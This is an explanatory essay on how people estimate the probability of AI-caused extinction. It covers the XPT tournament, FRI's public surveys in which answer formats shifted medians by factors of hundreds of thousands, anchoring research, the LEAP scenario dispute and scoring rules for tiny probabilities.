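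The collaboration does less to rule out group loyalty as an explanation. FRI picked people because they disagreed strongly and put them into groups called sceptical and concerned, which may have made it harder for them to back down. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks this is probably because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than because they want to fit in, but it has not separated the two explanations.

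### An audience that did move

Newcomers seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey taken at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on the case for expecting extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges of probability, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

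Even so, 61% of them chose the same range both times, while 33% chose a higher one the second time and 7% a lower one. Some of the 61% may have changed their minds a little, since a person could go from 42% to 58% without leaving the range. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before moved to a higher range, and none moved to a lower one. Two of the 10 self-described experts moved to a lower range, and none moved to a higher one.

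The newcomers changed their answers the most, which is not what one would expect if first answers were strong anchors. People who know less about a question are usually more open to anchoring, so the newcomers should have stuck most closely to the answer they had given about an hour earlier. They probably moved more because more of what they heard was new to them. Some may also have felt that a higher answer was expected after a talk like that, although the survey was anonymous. The event can't show that the XPT's participants were free of anchoring, but it suggests that having already heard the arguments is enough to make people unlikely to change their estimates much.

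### What the short-run forecasts can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others on AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

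The superforecasters did worse than the experts on each of the other three benchmarks, which test mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the scores that language models reached, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

So the assumption of slow change has led superforecasters to poor forecasts on AI, but it worked better in other areas. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a simple forecast of no change was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster.

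FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. People who were very worried about AI and people who were not had made rather similar short-run forecasts, so their accuracy about AI's progress could not do much to show which group was right about extinction.

Extinction also requires more than progress in AI. The systems would have to acquire dangerous goals or fall into dangerous hands, people would have to fail to stop them, and the human population would have to fall below 5,000, the XPT's threshold for extinction. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who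 now accepts that AI is progressing faster than expected therefore has reason to raise their estimate, but most of the disagreement would remain.

Waiting until 2100 might not settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters' median probability that AI will not cause extinction by then is 99.62%, and the experts' is 97%. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

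## How the answer format changes very small probabilities

Months of debate barely changed most participants' estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked members of the public about the same risk, their median answers fell by a factor of several hundred thousand.

FRI surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams and FRI. When asked for percentages, they gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether FRI had learned anything by asking the experts.

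FRI then surveyed the same people again and gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
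|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 5% is for extinction from any cause, while the 1 in 30 million is for AI alone. Some posts about the survey, including titotal's, compare the two, which doubles the larger ratio to 1.5 million.

AI's share of the total hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. So respondents may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how likely either was. Their first answers also don't seem to have influenced their second ones much.

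### Two changes at once

FRI introduced the examples and the 1-in-X format together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. titotal suspects that the format has a large effect by itself, because "1 in N" makes people think of things like winning the lottery. Others who discussed the result online thought the examples mattered more, since the probabilities of the rare events listed are also low anchors.

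One of them suggested an experiment to separate the two explanations. Some people would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and answer in percentages. Others would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and answer in the 1-in-X format. The first group should give the tiny answers if the examples are responsible, and the second group should if the format is responsible. Two more groups would cover the remaining combinations, percentages with common events and 1-in-X with rare events. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

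In a related test, FRI kept the 1-in-X format but removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. The examples clearly affected these respondents' answers. They may have used the list as a ranking and put extinction at the bottom, in which case their answers reflect where the list ended more than the size of the risk. Karger said that they could be badly miscalibrated, or could just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

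Some evidence suggests that format alone also has an effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less likely than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who wants to express a certain level of worry might therefore give a higher probability as a percentage than in the "1 in X" format. This effect would be in the same direction as the observed difference, but it gives no reason to expect a factor of 600,000.

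The lower answers are hard to defend as estimates, though that doesn't make 5% right. If the tournament's estimate of about 0.004% (1 in 25,000) for extinction from natural causes alone is roughly right, the public's 1 in 15 million for extinction from every cause is at least 600 times too low.

### What people mean by 5%

titotal argues that percentages may act as an anchor too. The percentages people meet in everyday life are nearly always between 1 and 100, so someone who thinks that extinction is very unlikely but possible might choose 5% because it is a low percentage. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger remembered it, Khan professed optimism and then said about 15%.

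Katja Grace replies to this kind of argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. A researcher who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number should enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. That is a good answer if people start with a tiny number and round it. It is less effective if they start with the words "very unlikely" rather than a number, and then look for a percentage to match.

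Grace also points out that many respondents gave 10% or more. It would be odd if they all meant minuscule risks, and also odd if the true distribution had many answers above 10% and few around 5%. But the median could be far too high even if everyone who gave a high answer meant it. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If they all meant it, but everyone below 10% really meant one in a million, the median would fall from 5% to one in a million. The mean would still be at least 3.8% (38% of respondents times 10%), compared with the 9% the survey found. So even if titotal is right about most respondents, the mean estimate could remain substantial.

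Grace also objects that the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones. The comparison with natural risks supports the second objection. Grace adds that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI should already have come across such examples and lowered theirs. Their answers were not lower, though this may be because worried people think about the subject more.

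The tournament counts against the strongest version of titotal's argument. Its participants entered numbers far below 1% in their forecasts for 2030, and some AI experts went as low as 1 in 100 billion. The experts also gave 0.004% for natural extinction, which makes it harder to attribute their 3% for AI to a reluctance to use small percentages.

But they had months to think, whereas the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes. Wording also affects people with technical training. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, found that AI researchers' forecasts depended on whether they were asked for a date or a probability. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every forecasting question.

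An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team, but expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, partly because superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities. A smaller effect seems likely, but even one a thousand times smaller than the public's would divide estimates by 600, turning the AI experts' 3% into 0.005%. By September 2024 FRI had not tried the new question on experts or superforecasters, and it does not appear to have published such a test since.

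### Other cues in the answer scale

On a scale of whole percentages, zero can mean that the respondent thinks something is impossible, gives it a one-in-a-million chance, or rounded down from 0.4%. Some forecasting sites accept only steps of one percentage point, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3% must choose between zero and 1%, which is more than three times too high. The difference between zero and a very small probability hardly affects a median of 5%, as Grace notes, but it matters a great deal when averaging log-odds, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

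Random errors near the end of a scale also tend to push estimates towards the middle. Someone whose considered view is 0.1% can err upwards by several percentage points but downwards by only 0.1. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this effect, along with a general tendency to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. The end-of-scale effect could raise the average estimate of a tiny risk even if nobody had an anchor in mind.

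Even a line with few labels can influence answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking cancer specialists to give probabilities by marking a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists complained that the line gave them very little guidance, and when they marked several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks partly for appearance.

A list of options gives respondents more help with small probabilities, but also more hints about what to answer. One survey on existential catastrophe from AI offered fourteen options below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two above 90% (95% and 100%). A critic objected that this made low answers look more normal. The finer steps at the low end are useful to someone choosing between 0.01% and 0.1%, but someone who thought the probability was 99% had to choose 95% or 100%. The critic also noted that the low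 options came first, but doubted that this mattered much.

### The dispute over three scenarios

A similar problem came up in November 2025 with FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and others about AI progress. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at that time. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher.

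In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the slowest option already involved a great deal of progress and so might anchor respondents to high expectations. Bouchard wanted that option to describe stagnation or only modest improvement.

An author of the FRI report replied that slower progress would still match the slow scenario best, and that the panellists could understand this. Some of them had even thought that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, pointed out that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28% and the rapid one 23%, which suggests that most of them didn't see the slow one as a high bar. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from one version of it.

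Bouchard is right about that. Tereick's figures show how respondents used the options, but the options may have influenced what they thought was normal. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people gave an outcome more probability when the question divided it into several parts. Splitting substantial progress into three scenarios, with no separate option for stagnation, could have had this effect. AI software engineering has since progressed enough to make that part of the slow scenario look unambitious, but this doesn't show whether the list influenced anyone in 2025. FRI says it is testing framing effects within the panel.

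The same question had another fault, unrelated to anchoring. FRI had reported the predicted shares of panellists as if they were probabilities. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best prediction for the share choosing "rapid" is about 35%, well above their own 23%. FRI corrected the report after titotal and Bouchard raised this, but said the error did not affect the main findings. It defended asking about the panel by saying that it can score those predictions in 2030.

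### Better ways to ask

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes several methods that FRI wanted to test, including asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. This may help people who have no feel for small numbers. In the interview with Karger, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure of 1 in 300,000 for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000.

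But this is also how psychologists produce anchoring, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel of fortune. The lightning figure is at least true and helps people understand how small 1 in 300,000 is, but it isn't evidence about AI. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also advises against comparing 1-in-X figures with different values of X, and a list of such examples encourages that comparison. A reasonable precaution would be to give different people different lists, some with mostly common events and others with mostly rare ones, and check whether the answers follow the lists.

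Another option is a logarithmic scale. *The Improbability Scale* defines improbability as −log₁₀(p), so an event that is certain scores 0 and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4. The public's two medians for AI-caused extinction, 2% and 1 in 30 million, would score 1.7 and 7.5. A commenter on Morris's post suggested a simple version in which people first choose the order of magnitude and then narrow it down. But people with no idea of the answer might still pick the middle of whatever scale they are given, which is 50% on a percentage scale and about 1 in 30,000 on an improbability scale from 0 to 9.

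Researchers could also ask each person in several formats. AI Impacts has averaged forecasts of AI timelines across different wordings, which is reasonable when the answers are fairly close. The public's answers are so far apart that the result depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%, while the average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 17,000. Showing people both of their answers and asking which one they would stand by, and why, would be more useful. Morris's commenter proposed a similar check, in which people see what each of their answers implies about the others and can then change them.

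Asking for a whole distribution has the best experimental support. Holm and colleagues asked 732 people about past prices of hotel rooms in Rome, after asking most of them whether the average was higher or lower than $134 or $546. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times larger when people gave a single average than when they gave a distribution of prices. This preregistered experiment is good evidence that asking for a distribution reduces anchoring. The distributions still leaned towards the anchor, though, and people who had seen either anchor gave narrower distributions than people who had seen none.

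Hotel prices vary from room to room, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't, so the method needs adapting. Tetlock proposed one version with Karger and Atanasov before the tournament. Forecasters would say, for example, how high the death toll from a cause would have to be before they considered it less than 50%, 1% or 0.1% likely. This lets forecasters choose the death tolls, but the researchers still choose the probabilities.

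Pavel Atanasov has since led a large experiment with FRI on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. In September 2024 Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that the team had data from only a few hundred people and didn't know whether the result would hold up. FRI does not appear to have published the final results.

### Why one in a million is so hard to check

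Suppose a forecaster gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, and the true chance of each is one in 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that none will happen, so a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 100 will probably look perfect. If the forecasts were right, it would take a million such events to expect one to happen, and the whole tournament had 172 questions.

Tetlock and his co-authors recommend a logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover, which should discourage people from writing zero when they mean "tiny". But if the event doesn't happen, the scores for forecasts of one in a million and one in 10 million differ by less than a millionth of a point. The scores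 differ substantially only if the event happens, and after extinction nobody would be left to compare them.

Karger's way around this is to test people on risks with known rates, such as death by lightning or by a falling fridge. Researchers can then see which format gives the most accurate answers and move on to harder questions, such as the risk from lightning in 50 years. This could show that a method helps people express small probabilities, but not that their probability for AI is right, because AI has no comparable record.

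A tiny estimate for AI therefore has to rest on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of an argument being flawed can be much larger than the probability it produces. Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in 30 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly 300 times the original estimate.

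The 1% in that example is a guess, and titotal warns against assuming that ignorance justifies a large number. He describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, out of modesty, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If the risk when the argument fails is one in a million instead of 1%, the overall risk from AI stays close to 1 in 30 million.
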